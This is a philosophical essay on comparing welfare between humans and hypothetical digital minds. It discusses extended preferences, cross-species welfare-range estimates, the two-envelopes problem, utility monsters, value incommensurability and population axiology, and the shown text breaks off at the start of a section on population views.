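When we say that thriving is better for the navigator than agony, we are comparing the navigator only with itself. We need a scale that covers both the navigator and Ana to judge whether the navigator's good days are better than Ana's, or whether a gain to it outweighs a loss to her.

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish comparisons of level (who is better off) from comparisons of unit (whose gain or loss is larger). They give an example of each in a companion paper. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and the gap between them was wider than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't. They hold that any theory of welfare must make sense of both claims.

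### What a being's choices leave open

Economists often measure how strongly someone prefers things from her choices between gambles. Suppose Ana prefers a day of sailing to a day of reading, and a day of reading to a day of toothache. If she is indifferent between reading for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of sailing and a 20% chance of toothache, we can give toothache a utility of 0, reading 80 and sailing 100. But −100, 60 and 100 would fit her choices equally well, since 80% of 100 plus 20% of −100 is 60. We can infer from her choices that reading lies four-fifths of the way from toothache to sailing, but not where zero is or how large a unit is.

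The navigator's choices might give us the same three numbers for three states of its own. Multiplying those numbers by a million would not change the choices they predict, so its best day could be far better or far worse than yours, and we could not tell which from its choices. We can match two thermometers with different scales by putting both in ice water and then in boiling water. To match Ana's scale with the navigator's in the same way, we would need to know already that two of her states were each as good as a particular state of the navigator's, but that is the comparison we were trying to make.

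The problem is worst for theories that equate welfare with satisfied preferences. Greaves and Lederman note that a hedonist can compare people's welfare by the similarity of their brain states, and an objective-list theorist can compare it by their circumstances. These methods may work for two humans, but the navigator's brain may have no parts that correspond to Ana's, and what is good for the navigator may not be on anyone's list.

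### Preferring to be someone else

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that preferences could supply a common scale if they covered more than a person's own situation. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Philosophers call this an extended preference. A full set of extended preferences ranks both people's situations in one order, which gives comparisons of level. Preferences between gambles on those situations would give comparisons of unit. Greaves and Lederman defend the idea against critics who find it incoherent, arguing that a person can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus even without ever being able to bring either about.

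Harsanyi argued that everyone's extended preferences would ultimately agree, because people would rank lives the same way once the description of each life included the causes of the person's tastes, such as genes and upbringing. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, rejects this argument because he thinks it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example of his that Greaves and Lederman use, Olga values understanding more than money and prefers an academic's life, while Neil prefers a banker's. Olga's upbringing also leads her to prefer an academic's life *with* an academic's tastes and upbringing to a banker's life with a banker's. Adding upbringing to the description of each life does not stop Olga's own upbringing from shaping her preference.

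If extended preferences differ, combining them can lead to contradictions. Suppose Ana and the navigator each want a warm climate for themselves rather than a cold one. Suppose also that everyone, including both of them, would rather be Ana in the cold than the navigator in the warm, and would rather be the navigator in the cold than Ana in the warm. If we respect each being's preferences about its own life, and also respect unanimous preferences, we get a circle:

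1. Ana in the warm is better off than Ana in the cold, because she prefers it.
2. Ana in the cold is better off than the navigator in the warm, because everyone agrees.
3. The navigator in the warm is better off than the navigator in the cold, because it prefers it.
4. The navigator in the cold is better off than Ana in the warm, because everyone agrees.

Ana and the navigator can have these preferences without either being inconsistent, because each thinks the other would be better off in the cold. Greaves and Lederman argue that a defender of extended preferences has three ways to respond, each with a drawback. One is to let such disagreements stand, but then her theory will sometimes conflict with what a being prefers for itself, even though those preferences were supposed to determine its welfare.

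She can instead require informed people to prefer whatever is in fact better, while letting them disagree about the rest. Two lives will then be comparable only if no two informed people rank them in opposite ways. If even one informed person thought education made a life worse, a life with more education would not be better than an otherwise identical life with less. If the people consulted included baskers and planners, very few pairs of lives would be comparable.

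The remaining response is to require all informed people to agree completely. Robert's informed preferences could then depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he does not care about her. The theory would also be circular, because preferences would count as rational only if they matched the facts about welfare that they were supposed to explain.

Even without these difficulties, we would still have to combine many people's extended preferences into one ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Greaves and Lederman show that a related problem arises here. They recommend giving up the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Broome concludes that nobody could compare people's welfare if preferences were the only evidence about it, and he takes this to refute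 the view that preferences are the only evidence.

Greaves and Lederman briefly describe two alternatives. One is to compare states by their position in each being's own ranking, so that Ana's tenth-best state is exactly as good for her as the navigator's tenth-best is for it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object that methods that give every agent "equal say" in this way might weight a digital thermostat the same as a psychologically complex mind. The other is to assume there are basic facts about how strongly each being wants things. This would make comparisons possible in principle, but nobody has explained how to discover those facts about a mind like the navigator's.

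### Estimating welfare from outside

The most developed attempt to measure welfare across species, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, relies on biology and behaviour. Rethink Priorities published estimates for 11 farmed species in 2023. The philosopher Bob Fischer then edited a book about the project, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), which describes the results as tentative. The book notes that there is no accepted method for comparing welfare between species, since existing tools only compare welfare within a species.

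The project estimates each species' welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst welfare a being can have at a given time. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5, a tenth of the human range. Moving a hen from −2.5 to −1.25 gains 1.25 units, or 2.5% of the distance from neutral to the best human state. The best human state here means the average welfare of an average human in full health, so it is probably below the most intense pleasure humans can feel.

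Rethink Priorities assumes hedonism and holds that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. It also assumes that welfare can go as far above neutral as below, which affects the value of particular reforms but not the size of the ranges. No instrument measures the intensity of a feeling, so the researchers inferred it in four steps:

1. They made assumptions about what pleasure and pain evolved to do, such as helping animals learn or giving them a common currency for decisions.
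2. They chose observable traits that might reflect differences in those functions. One is reversal learning, in which an animal stops a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switches to another.
3. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of over 90 such traits.
4. They built several models for turning this evidence into numbers, dropped some of them, and combined the rest in computer simulations.

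The researchers also adjusted the results for the probability that each species is sentient and for how fast it might experience time. They based the second adjustment on the flicker rate at which a light starts to look steady, though they gave only about a 40% chance that this roughly tracks the speed of experience. The table shows some of the 2023 results, with the human range set at 1.

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
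|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The intervals are more informative than the medians. The interval for chickens runs from one five-hundredth of the human range to almost nine-tenths of it. Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders and admits that it has no independent way to check them. It doubts that bees have a larger range than salmon, but keeps the result because it has no principled way to adjust the scores. It also argues that rejecting hedonism might reduce the estimates by about two-thirds but not by much more, because most other theories of welfare also treat pleasure and pain as very important.

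In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the basic method did not change between the original project and the book, though the mix of models did. He still thinks many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones. The 2023 estimates left out a model that treats all species as having equal welfare ranges, because critics could say it biased the results in favour of animals. The book gives that model a weight of 10%, alongside 30% for one based on the nervous system and 60% for one that adds up traits.

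Much of this method fails for a mind that shares no ancestry with humans. The evolutionary assumptions might explain why intense feelings would go with learning and decision-making in animals, but an engineer could build a mind that had one without the other. The basker feels intense pleasure but would do badly on most tests of learning and decision-making, while the planner would do very well on them but has no welfare range under hedonism. If a mind guarded its injuries as a dog does, that would be some evidence of pain, but we are confident about the dog partly because its brain is similar to ours and we share ancestors. If none of a mind's behaviour were familiar, we would lack even the behavioural evidence.

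There would also be no scientific literature to search. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that good evidence that an animal *lacks* a trait is rare, and that many of the least understood traits concern emotion. The project counts missing data against a species, which is cautious for salmon but would give a mind a tiny welfare range simply because nobody had studied it. The model based on the nervous system would give zero to a mind without neurons, whatever it felt, and the flicker test would give no information about the navigator, which cannot see. According to *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Fischer thinks the method does not apply even to silkworms or simpler organisms.

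### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose we know only that the navigator's welfare range is equally likely to be ten times a human's or one tenth of it. In human units, its expected range is (10 + 0.1)/2, or 5.05, so raising one navigator from its worst state to its best seems about five times as valuable as doing the same for a human. If we use the navigator's range as the unit instead, the human's range is either one tenth or ten, so its expected value is also 5.05, and helping the human seems about five times as valuable. Changing the unit reverses the result, although our evidence is the same.

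The problem is named after an older puzzle, in which you hold one of two envelopes and one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains *x*, the other contains either 2*x* or *x*/2, which averages 1.25*x*, so it seems you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat *x* as a fixed amount, when it is the smaller sum in one case and the larger in the other. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* credits Brian Tomasik with raising the version about welfare and says that Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky have made similar points.

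The calculation in human units treats the human range as the same size in both cases, while the calculation in navigator units treats the navigator's range as the same size. The difference is easier to see on an imaginary neutral scale:

| Assumption | If the navigator's range is ten times the human's | If it is a tenth | Expected human range | Expected navigator range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human range is fixed | Human 1, navigator 10 | Human 1, navigator 0.1 | 1 | 5.05 |
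| Navigator range is fixed | Human 1, navigator 10 | Human 100, navigator 10 | 50.5 | 10 |
| Neither is fixed | Human 1, navigator 10 | Human 10, navigator 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The ratios are the same in every row, but the navigator has the higher expected value in the first, the human in the second and neither in the last. Knowing the possible ratios and their probabilities is therefore not enough to determine which has the higher expected value.

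*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes treating the uncertainty as relative to what we experience directly, which keeps the human range fixed, as in the first row of the table. *Welfare and moral weights* says that normalising by human welfare in this way would increase the priority given to nonhumans. A reader commenting on *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* asks whether a sentient alien would object to this choice of unit. If the alien fixed its own range instead, it would conclude that humans should come first.

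Ana and the navigator could both be reasoning well, because each knows different experiences from the inside. But Ana knows how bad toothache is only compared with her other experiences, which doesn't tell her how bad it is on a scale that includes the navigator's. Treating the human range as fixed lets her make decisions consistently, though she could not present the result as a neutral measurement. To pool what they know, they would need something like the judge whose existence Sobel and Rosati doubted.

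*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* reports that Tomasik considers the ordinary puzzle solvable but not the moral one, in which the two cases come from different moral theories. In his view, the numbers each theory assigns have meaning only within that theory. The post replies that Rethink Priorities avoids this problem because it does not combine different theories. So it matters why we are uncertain about the navigator. If we accept hedonism and wonder only how intensely the navigator feels, both possibilities at least concern the same kind of quantity. If we are unsure whether hedonism is true, we also need a way to compare rival theories.

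*Multiplier arguments are often flawed* recommends another approach, which is to work out the result in each case before averaging. Suppose we can move either one human or twenty navigators from their worst state to their best. The navigators gain 200 times as much as the human in one case and twice as much in the other, so helping them produces more welfare whichever unit we use. With only five navigators, the gains are 50 times the human's in one case and half in the other, so which choice produces more welfare depends on the unit.

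### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. He used it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster to increase total welfare. The objection assumes that someone can compare the monster's gains with other people's losses. If nobody could, a utilitarian would have no way to tell whether a creature was a utility monster.

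Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make Nozick's "utility monster" real. They use the less insulting term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare for itself. They distinguish this efficiency from having a higher moral status.

They list nine ways in which digital minds could produce more welfare from the same resources. Some of these do not require a scale across different kinds of mind, because they involve more of a kind of experience we already know. A digital mind might have experiences just like a human's but need far fewer resources. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. A digital mind could also run thousands of times faster, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Or it could spend more of its time in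 the happiest states humans know, because its designers had removed boredom and other mechanisms that reduce pleasure over time.

Software is also easy to copy, so digital minds could become extremely numerous. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse the efficiency of one mind with the combined claims of many. This is a fair criticism of their definition, since a population can be huge even if none of its members benefits more from resources than a human does. Its combined claims could still be enormous.

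If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, a digital mind could also have high welfare because its preferences are extremely easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. On an objective-list theory, it could achieve more, know more or have deeper friendships than any human.

The last three possibilities most need a common scale. The first of these is that a digital mind might feel pleasures more intense than any human could. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, but it cannot gain as much per second from any single meal or sexual act. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, but a designer of digital minds would not have to limit pleasure in this way. This is some reason to think that more intense pleasures than ours are possible,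 but not a way to estimate how much more intense they could be.

A digital mind might also have superhumanly strong preferences, but the problem about choices applies here too, since choices show only how strong a preference is relative to the same being's other preferences. Finally, minds of a different size might produce welfare more efficiently. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get larger, a fixed budget produces the most welfare when spent on vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

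Some practical conclusions may not require an exact scale. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare would consider the second division about 99.99% as good as the first. Because digital minds could make the world astronomically rich, the 0.01% share might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. This compromise works if the super-beneficiaries' welfare grows roughly in proportion to their resources, however large their welfare ranges are.

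### Is there a fact to find?

Hedonists who think that pleasures have definite, comparable amounts believe there is a fact about whether the basker's pleasure is greater than Ana's. Such comparisons need not cover every case. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models them as an incomplete ranking of "psychophysical states". Such a ranking might place a human in agony below a thriving navigator without ranking a human's ordinary good day against a navigator's.

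Greaves and Lederman think some comparisons between people are obviously correct, such as the one between Queen Victoria and the slave. These cases are a strong reason to reject theories that rule out all comparisons. They give less support to comparisons with the basker, because they all involve humans, who have similar bodies and can tell one another how they feel.

Someone might instead say that the scale is partly conventional. We could decide that every mind's best state counts as 100 and its worst as 0. Unlike choosing metres over feet, which never changes which of two tables is longer, this choice can change who should receive help. Its proponents therefore have to defend it morally, perhaps as a fair way to treat beings whose welfare we cannot compare. Others may regard equal ranges as a fact. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of a book by Tatjana Višak, Faria (2024)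 says that we must first determine whether species have equal or varying capacities for welfare. People could also combine evidence with convention. If evidence showed that the navigator's range was between one tenth and ten times a human's, they could agree to treat the two as equal without pretending to have measured them.

If welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences, and the only facts about preferences are how each being ranks its own options, there may be no fact about how one being's welfare compares with another's. We could still say that a change was better for every being it affected. But that would rarely help us choose between the human future and the successor future, since they contain different beings.

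The answer may vary from one pair of minds to another. If a digital mind has experiences just like Ana's, hedonists can compare the two as they would compare two humans. The planner has no feelings to compare, so a desire theorist who wants to measure its welfare on Ana's scale must either defend the idea that there are basic facts about how strong desires are or adopt a convention.

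## What follows if there are many goods with no common measure?

Even with a perfect scale of welfare, some pluralists could not rank the human future against the successor future. They may think that knowledge or beauty has final value apart from anyone's welfare, or that welfare itself consists of several goods. Either way, they have to weigh one kind of good against another, and they cannot add these goods up without a common unit.

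Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the modern use of "incommensurable" in ethics to a 1958 lecture in which Berlin suggested that different kinds of liberty may be absolute values with no common measure. Their example of a conflict between such values comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose during the Second World War between joining the French resistance in England and staying to look after his elderly mother. The student might have known exactly how each choice would turn out and still have been unable to say whether his country or his mother had the stronger claim. This challenges the monist reply that he just didn't know which choice would do more good. Andersson and Herlitz think the burden of proof falls on anyone who insists that one option must be better or that the two must be equally good.

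Joseph Raz gives a further reason to doubt that all goods have an exchange rate. He argues that refusing to trade time with one's spouse for money is part of what it is to be married. If so, someone who put a price on the successors' closest bonds might have misunderstood those bonds. However, married people take jobs that keep them away from home, so refusing to *name* a price doesn't show that no comparison is possible.

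### A list that may be incomplete

A pluralist's list of goods comes from human life. Suppose hers consists of pleasure, knowledge, friendship, achievement and beauty, and the successor future contains none of them. It could still be very valuable if it is rich in a sixth good that no human has thought of. She also cannot assume the future is worth at least zero, because her list of evils may be incomplete too.

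People sometimes discover such gaps within a human life. In *Wisdom and Perspective*, Tiberius (2005) argues that we can learn about some values only by becoming absorbed in them. One of her examples is a reserved businessman in Ann Patchett's novel *Bel Canto*, who discovers romantic love while he is a hostage and may soon die. Reflection could not have led him to it, because he didn't know anything was missing. But other people could have told him about love, whereas nobody can tell us about a good that only the successors have experienced. Tiberius does not claim that any truths about value are beyond the reach of reflection.

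A hedonist can defend a list of goods with one entry by arguing that nothing except pleasure could be good for its own sake. A pluralist could likewise look for a principle that all goods must satisfy. If she has only collected goods one at a time, she has no reason to think her list is complete.

The gap also affects what the evaluator's rankings mean. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, allows that "overall" goodness may be just a list of the relevant considerations. For a career, these might include salary, interesting work and time for family. If overall goodness consists of six goods and the evaluator knows five, she can correctly rank the human future higher on those five and still be wrong about which future is better overall. Chang thinks we can settle by stipulation some questions about what belongs on a list, such as whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards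 creativity. Stipulation won't work for the sixth good, because leaving it off the list wouldn't make it worthless.

### Neither better nor equal

Even a complete list might not produce a ranking. Suppose an evaluator knows every good in both futures and concludes that neither is better. She might infer that they are equally good, but the small-improvement argument is meant to show that this does not follow:

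1. Neither the human future nor the successor future is better than the other.
2. The human future with one extra fine string quartet is better than the original human future.
3. The human future with the extra quartet is still not better than the successor future.
4. If the two original futures were equally good, anything better than the human future would also be better than the successor future.
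5. So the two original futures are not equally good.

Raz applies the same test to the choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The most serious objection is that the first and third premises may reflect only the evaluator's ignorance. Perhaps one future is slightly better and the evaluator cannot tell which.

Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what she could be missing, since she is the authority on how they taste to her. Chang also imagines a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work in detail and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for that conclusion, not just a lack of evidence either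 way.

These replies work much less well for the successor future. Nobody has experienced it or studied it as the committee studied the candidates. A real evaluator would have to say "I can't tell which is better", and that admission does not support the first premise.

Chang's more abstract version of the argument does not require acquaintance with the particular options. Suppose there is a long series of human futures, each containing one more quartet than the last, and that the poorest is worse than the successor future and the richest is better. If one quartet can never turn a worse future into a better one, some future in the series must be neither better nor worse than the successor future. That future cannot be equally good either. If it were, removing half a quartet's worth of value would make it worse and adding half would make it better, so a difference of one quartet would turn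 a worse future into a better one, contrary to the premise.

A monist would reject the assumption about quartets. If both futures' goods were amounts of a single thing, one quartet could decide which future was better. The abstract argument is therefore most useful to someone who already accepts pluralism and wants to know what it implies.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz concludes that options like these are incomparable, and that there is nothing more to say about how they compare.

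Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth way for things to compare. This matters to her because she believes a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. But her 2002 article does not explain how to choose between options that are on a par, so someone who accepted parity would still need advice about which future to prefer.

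The philosopher John Broome thinks the problem is vagueness. To illustrate how Broome sets out such cases, Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, lines up sculptors in order of creativity and compares each with Mozart. The sculptors at one end are clearly less creative than Mozart, and those at the other may be more creative. Broome holds that for those in between, it is neither true nor false that the sculptor is more creative, just as it is neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. According to Andersson and Herlitz, he also argues that this vagueness leaves no room for incomparability or parity, but his argument relies on a principle that many philosophers reject.

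Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness. Her separate argument against Broome concerns how we could settle these cases if we had to. If Jack must classify Herbert, who is balding, as "bald" or "not bald", and already knows everything about Herbert's hair, he may as well flip a coin. If Jill classifies Herbert the other way, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if they differ over whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making many people happy, they do have something to argue about, and flipping a coin would not settle it.

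The same seems true of the two futures. It would be strange to announce that "better" will from now on apply to the human future and consider the matter closed. Broome's defenders could reply that evaluative words are vague in a different way from "bald", so that their unclear cases always leave room for argument. Chang admits that this kind of vagueness might exist but says someone would have to explain it.

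### Trifles and masterpieces

Chang's argument for parity starts from the fact that very different things are sometimes easy to compare. Mozart and Michelangelo may be hard to rank for creativity, but Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary, very bad sculptor. More generally, a trivial instance of one good is almost always worse than an outstanding instance of another.

Chang imagines a chain of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect. She finds it hard to believe that such a small change could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart when the previous sculptor was comparable with him. If it never does, every sculptor in the chain is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Since neither Michelangelo nor Mozart is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative, they must be related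 in a fourth way. Elson asks whether this argument works like the one that says removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, which seems to prove that a single grain is a heap.

Chang accepts two limits on her argument that matter for unfamiliar minds. The first is that a long series of small changes can introduce a new good. If a lawyer's salary rises gradually from $82,000 to $515,600, she eventually joins the upper class, which may be a separate consideration from the money. Gradual changes to a mind could likewise introduce a good that humans do not recognise, so an evaluator comparing each step between a human life and a successor's might not notice that the comparison now involved a new good.

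The second is that we must be able to trade the goods off against each other. Suppose we cannot, and we count one future as better than another only if it is at least as good for both humans and successors, and better for one of them. A future worth 10 to humans and 9 to successors is then incomparable with one worth 9 to humans and 10 to successors. Raising the human score in the second future from 9 to 10 makes it better than the first. Here a small change makes two incomparable futures comparable, so Chang's argument does not apply.

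To apply the contrast between trifles and masterpieces to the successor future, an evaluator would also have to know which of its goods are trifling. Suppose the successors spend ten thousand years arranging dust around a star, and then a single pulse of light passes between two of them. The dust might be their equivalent of doodling and the pulse their equivalent of *The Magic Flute*, or the other way round. Their behaviour provides some evidence, since beings tend to protect what they prize, but this evidence can mislead. Humans put gold in vaults and let children handle paintings that later turn out to be masterpieces. An evaluator also cannot safely assume that shrinking the successor future to one mind for one second would leave only a trifle, because a second of the unknown good might be worth more than a human lifetime.

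Chang's conclusion could still be true of the two futures, because a chain can connect them even if no one can find it. The futures would then be comparable, but that fact would be of no use to us.

### What can still be ranked

A pluralist without a common unit can rank one future below another if it is worse on every good. She can sometimes rank other pairs by considering different weightings. In the table, four futures contain only knowledge and friendship, and the evaluator considers any weighting reasonable if it gives knowledge between 30% and 70% of the total weight.

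| Future | Knowledge | Friendship | Value with 30% on knowledge | Value with 70% on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Sociable | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Balanced | 8 | 7 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Meagre | 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The meagre future is worse than each of the others on both goods. The balanced future has less knowledge than the scholarly one and less friendship than the sociable one, but it ranks above both under every weighting in the range. The scholarly future ranks above the sociable one under some weightings and below it under others, so she cannot rank them. All these weightings belong to a single theory with two goods, and uncertainty between rival theories is a separate problem.

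Suppose that the sociable future also contains an unknown good. The evaluator has no score for this good and no reasonable range of weights, so she can now say that the balanced future is better only if it contains at least as much of that good. Even a future that is worse on every listed good may not be worse overall. The safest comparisons are therefore between nearly identical futures, such as the successor future with and without a painful disease, because any unknown goods in one are probably in the other too.

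If a ranking is incomplete, there may be no best option. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that it is rational to choose any option as long as no available alternative is better. Andersson and Herlitz point out that a series of such choices can end badly. Suppose one generation can have either the improved human future, with its extra quartet, or the successor future, and chooses the successor future. The next generation can keep the successor future or switch to the original human future, and it switches. Sen's rule allows both choices, since neither generation chose something worse than its alternative. Yet they end up with the original human future when they could have had the improved one. A single person could avoid this by remembering what she had turned down, but generations centuries apart might not coordinate like that.

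### Incomplete rankings and risk

Another difficulty arises when we do not know which future an act will bring about. Hare (2010) describes someone who has no preference between two things and still has none after either is slightly improved, or "sweetened". Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents Hare's puzzle with two closed boxes, each containing a voucher for a different holiday. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box, and a small bonus goes into the larger box either way.

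The same puzzle arises for policies that affect the future. Suppose that an unknown fact is equally likely to be true or false, and that the policies lead to these outcomes:

| Policy | If the fact is true | If the fact is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | Human future, slightly improved | Successor future, slightly improved |
| Plain | Successor future | Human future |

If the fact is true, the sweetened policy leads to the improved human future and the plain one to the successor future. If it is false, the sweetened policy leads to the improved successor future and the plain one to the human future. In both cases neither result is better than the other, so the evaluator knows that she would have no preference if she learned the truth. Hare calls the view that she may defer to her better-informed self "deferentialism", and according to a review of his book *The Limits of Kindness*, it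 sounds well motivated.

But each policy gives her an even chance of a human future and an even chance of a successor future, and the sweetened policy improves both. Let the human future be worth 10, the successor future *x*, and each improvement 1. The sweetened policy then has an expected value of (11 + *x* + 1)/2 and the plain one (10 + *x*)/2, so the sweetened policy's is higher by 1 whatever *x* is. Prospectism is the view that this settles the matter, and Hare defends it against deferentialism. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also argues for comparing such gambles by the chances they give of better outcomes, even when some outcomes are not comparable. On the other side, Doody shows that no theory of choice for such cases can satisfy a handful of constraints that each seem plausible.

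Prospectism seems the better view here. The sweetened policy gives the evaluator better versions of both futures with the same chances, and having no preference between two outcomes gives her no reason to choose the plain policy. Prospectism allows her to recommend measures that would improve whichever future arrives, such as preventing a disease that would torment both humans and successors. But it gives her little guidance on policies that change the chances. If another policy raised the chance of the human future from 50% to 60% and reduced that of the successor future to 40%, its expected value would be higher only if *x* were less than 10.

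### Adding goods or multiplying them

If knowledge and friendship have no common unit, adding their scores seems arbitrary. Measuring knowledge in units a tenth of the size would multiply every knowledge score by ten, so knowledge would count for ten times as much in the sum. If we multiply the scores instead, the same change makes every product ten times as large, and the order of the futures stays the same. Multiplication requires a true zero for each good, but not a common unit.

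Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may well be a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their simple model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and no factor affects another. Their figures correspond to five factors, which gives the average future a value of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures fall below 0.034, while a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48.

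If we average the same five factors instead of multiplying them, the mean is 0.5 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.87, so an ordinary future is more than half as good as an exceptional one. About seven in ten futures reach at least half the 99.9th-percentile value, compared with fewer than two in a hundred when we multiply.

The difference arises because one low score can make the whole product low. Moorhouse and MacAskill give six factors scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. They compare this to people who have chronic pain or severe depression but whose lives go well in every other way. Such people's wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives.

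This is a good reason to think that some goods depend on one another. But pain and depression can keep someone from enjoying her friends and her work, so they may lower several scores at once. If so, a sum of the scores could also explain why they do so much harm.

The model's results also depend on the factors being independent. If all five factors rose and fell together with the quality of institutions, so that they always had the same score, the average product would be about 0.17, and about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the future at the 99.9th percentile. Very good futures would still be uncommon, but much less so than in the original model.

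A pluralist who thinks that each good is valuable for its own sake has a more basic reason to reject multiplying the scores. If the basker scores zero for autonomy, multiplication makes its centuries of intense pleasure worth nothing, and more pleasure would add nothing. Pleasure would then have value only when every other good on the list is also present.

An incomplete list makes this worse. If the successors' unknown good is one of the factors and humans have none of it, the human future is worth zero, however happy and wise its people are. The successor future is also worth zero if friendship is a factor and the successors have no friendships. A pluralist could avoid these results by giving each factor a minimum above zero, or by multiplying only goods that depend on one another and adding the rest. But she would then have to decide which goods to multiply together, and she has no way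 to decide this for an unknown good.

Sums and products are also value functions, so they rank every pair of futures. Raz and Chang would reject such a complete ranking. If two futures have equal products, even the smallest improvement to one makes it better than the other, as long as none of its factors is zero. Anyone persuaded by the small-improvement argument must therefore regard both methods as approximations at best.

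Moorhouse and MacAskill's more formal argument that most futures fall far short of the best also assumes that any two prospects (sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities) can be ranked. They call this "a very substantive assumption" and accept that a theory that treats some outcomes as incomparable is not obviously unreasonable.

Moorhouse and MacAskill need the assumption because they measure a future's value by finding a gamble that is exactly as good. If the successor future is as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction, its value is 0.6. But suppose it is worse than any such gamble with more than an 80% chance of the best future, better than any with less than a 30% chance, and incomparable with all those in between. Then no single number gives its value. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, so there would be no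 answer to whether the successor future is mostly great.

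## How do theories of population cope with minds of different kinds?

Suppose we could measure the lifetime welfare of humans and navigators on one scale, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. We would still need a population axiology to rank the human future against the successor future, because the two futures contain different beings and probably different numbers of them.

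### Four ways of adding up lives

Most of the debate is about four views. In the formulas below, a population contains *n* minds with lifetime welfare levels u₁, u₂, …, uₙ.

| View | Value of the population |
|---|---|
| Total | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ |
| Average | (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n |
| Critical-level | (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c) |
| Variable-value | g(n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n |

The critical level, *c*, is the welfare level at which adding a life makes the world neither better nor worse. If *c* is zero, the critical-level view is the same as the total view. Its defenders usually set *c* above zero, so adding a life worth living can still make the world worse. On the variable-value view, g(n) grows more and more slowly as the population grows, and eventually levels off. This view is therefore close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones.

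In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) uses these views to ask whether it would be better for humanity to survive. He counts every being with moral status, human or not, and for simplicity gives them all equal status. His non-human examples are mostly existing animals, because he thinks reasoning about very alien digital minds easily gets lost in "conceptual fog". Animals are a reasonable substitute here, since even an example about lizards can show what a theory implies about vast numbers of modest lives.

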